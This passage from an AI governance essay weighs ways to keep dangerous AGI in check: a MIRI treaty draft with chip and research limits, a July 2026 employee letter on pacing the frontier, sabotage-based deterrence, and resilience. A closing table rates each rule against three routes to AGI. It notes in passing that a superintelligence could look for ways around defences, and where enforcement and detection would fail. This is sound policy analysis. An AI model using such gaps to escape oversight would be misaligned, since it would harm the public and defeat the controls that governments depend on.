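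In a separate post, MIRI's Technical Governance Team argues that the treaty could work even if some countries refused to join, because its members could control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That is a reasonable answer if a country outside the treaty wants to build a giant LLM, but it offers little help against a group that can train an AGI on hardware it already owns.

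### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips, partly because limits on chips could fail. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in about four years, and developers could then do it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different kind of AI would probably need far less computation, and they write that the agreement "would not be robust" to its success.

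Article VIII of the draft therefore covers research that would significantly advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to enforce, including more efficient training methods, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. It also allows governments to restrict other kinds of AI research, and the commentary mentions brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

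This rule comes closest, of those considered here, to dealing with a cheap new design before anyone builds it. But governments would have to enforce it against people instead of data centres. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and rewarding whistleblowers. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that the people critical to their progress probably number in the hundreds. That may be few enough to monitor. But they concede that an alternative to today's AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware".

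The draft would restrict another kind of AI only if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. If the warning time is as short as Byrnes expects, officials might have no reason to restrict it until very late. Restricting every theory of how the cortex learns would also hold back research on epilepsy and dementia.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says the dangerous work comes from researchers who play with small models and publish their papers and code online. He thinks regulation of this activity is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. That seems too dismissive, because a restriction can slow research without catching everyone who breaks it. Scher and colleagues point out that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. If finding the brain's algorithm takes many people building on one another's work, a ban on funding and publishing that work could delay the discovery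 by years.

They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Those biologists knew which experiments worried them, whereas nobody can yet say which theory of the cortex would lead to AGI.

Other writers doubt that governments could check compliance even for LLMs. In a Hoover Institution paper, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) argues that AI is fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses because compliance is hard to verify. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because today's leading AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Koonin's objection becomes stronger if AGI needs less computing power.

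### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories warned that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone (text reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Amodei signed the statement, which doesn't call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

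The request resembles what *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls an off switch, meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments halt AI development. Someone who doubts a halt is needed now could still want governments to be able to order one later.

The letter doesn't name a design. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a chosen level of capability, which would be technology-neutral. Whether it would cover a new design that needs little compute depends on the tools governments develop. If governments track chips, they can slow down giant LLMs but would miss a small brain-like AGI. The letter's focus on the frontier also directs attention to the leading companies, but the next paradigm might start somewhere else.

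### When opposition to LLMs helps their replacements

Byrnes is more worried about campaigns that target LLMs in particular. He says that researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies by telling campaigners that they dislike LLMs too. They often describe their work using words like "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". Byrnes thinks most of them sincerely believe their designs would be safer, which makes it easier for them to convince colleagues and regulators.

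LeCun's case for planning agents fits this description. A government that accepted his criticism of LLMs might fund his design before anyone had worked out what to put in its cost module. Newport's proposal to act against the LLM companies for their conduct could have a similar effect if the money and researchers moved to new companies that the rules didn't cover.

Even so, restrictions on LLMs could delay a new design, because researchers use LLMs to write code and look for ideas, and demand for LLMs pays for much of the growth in computing power. Byrnes himself would choose a pause if he had to take a side, partly for these reasons and partly because he hasn't ruled out that LLMs could become superintelligent. Campaigners could avoid much of the problem by opposing unsafe development of superintelligence, whatever method is used to build it, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

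### Threats of sabotage

States might also deter each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe this kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to gain a decisive advantage through superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

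A simple calculation shows why deterrence depends on rivals being able to find the project. Suppose a state would gain 10 from reaching superintelligence first and lose 5 if a rival stopped it. If *p* is the chance that a rival finds and stops the project in time, the expected value of trying is:

10 × (1 − *p*) − 5 × *p*

This is negative only when *p* is above two-thirds. For a huge data centre, *p* might be 90%, and the state would expect to lose 3.5 by trying. For a small team with ordinary computers, *p* might be 10%, and the state would expect to gain 8.5. The numbers are invented, but deterring a project that rivals probably couldn't find would take a much larger penalty.

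Spies could look for researchers instead of buildings, which would help if the project employed famous ones. But a new design could come from a private group that no state controls. Threatening the group's government would achieve little if that government didn't know about the group either. Sabotage would also work poorly against general intelligence that emerges from many interacting agents. The agents would run in ordinary data centres in many countries, perhaps including the attacker's own, alongside the computers of banks and hospitals.

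### Resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should mainly try to make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They want many of the defences to be outside the AI system, such as email filters, which can stop a fraudulent message whether a person, an LLM or some other machine wrote it. They doubt that governments can keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost keeps falling. Scher and colleagues also point to the falling cost but conclude that governments must restrict research.

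Software repairs are an example of resilience that can work for any route to AGI. OpenAI is telling the software's maintainers about the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the update, no attacker can exploit them, whatever kind of AI it uses. Unlike a capability threshold or a chip limit, this protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a new AI exists.

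Nielsen favours similar defences against engineered viruses, partly because safeguards inside a model can be cheap to remove. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open LLM to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Defences in the physical world are harder to remove, but they cost much more. By 2014, for example, the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen also repeats a half-serious observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much as San Francisco property, so people might afford much safer buildings if biological disasters became common.

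A policy of resilience works only if defences are possible and ready in time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, which would give people a good chance to adapt. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that advanced AI would lead to at least one catastrophic technology too hard to defend against. They add that even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the advantage at first. For instance, an AI might be able to break into hospital computers years before every hospital had replaced its old software.

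A sudden new paradigm would make this worse, since nobody could refit a country's buildings in Byrnes's two years. Better filters and software would also be weak protection against a superintelligence looking for ways around them. But governments can begin this work now without knowing which route leads to AGI, and much of it would also help against human criminals and natural diseases.

### How each rule fares on three routes

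Governments can combine these rules, but the benefit depends on whether the rules fail in different circumstances. If three rules each miss one dangerous project in ten and their failures are independent, all three will miss only one project in 1,000. But if all three rely on dangerous projects needing a big data centre, they could all miss the same one in ten.

In the table, a rule "holds" for a route if its main assumption is probably true for that route, "weakens" if the assumption is only partly true, and "fails" if it is probably false.

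| Rule | Large-scale LLMs | Cheap new design | Many interacting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Holds, if tests keep up with the models | Weakens: its developers might not test it in time, or at all | Weakens: each agent may seem harmless when tested alone |
| Duties on large developers | Holds | Fails, unless a large company builds it | Weakens: they cover one company's agents but not a group from unrelated companies |
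| Limits on chips and training | Holds, if the main powers cooperate | Fails: it needs too few chips | Weakens: people could still combine existing models |
| Limits on research | Holds, because the work needs large teams | Weakens: small groups are hard to find | Weakens: general ability might emerge from ordinary products without new research |
| Threats of sabotage | Holds between states that can find each other's data centres | Fails: there may be no visible target | Fails: there is no single target |
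| Resilience | Holds against misuse if defences are ready, but weakens against a superintelligence | Weakens: there may be little time to prepare | Holds against familiar attacks, but weakens if many systems fail together |
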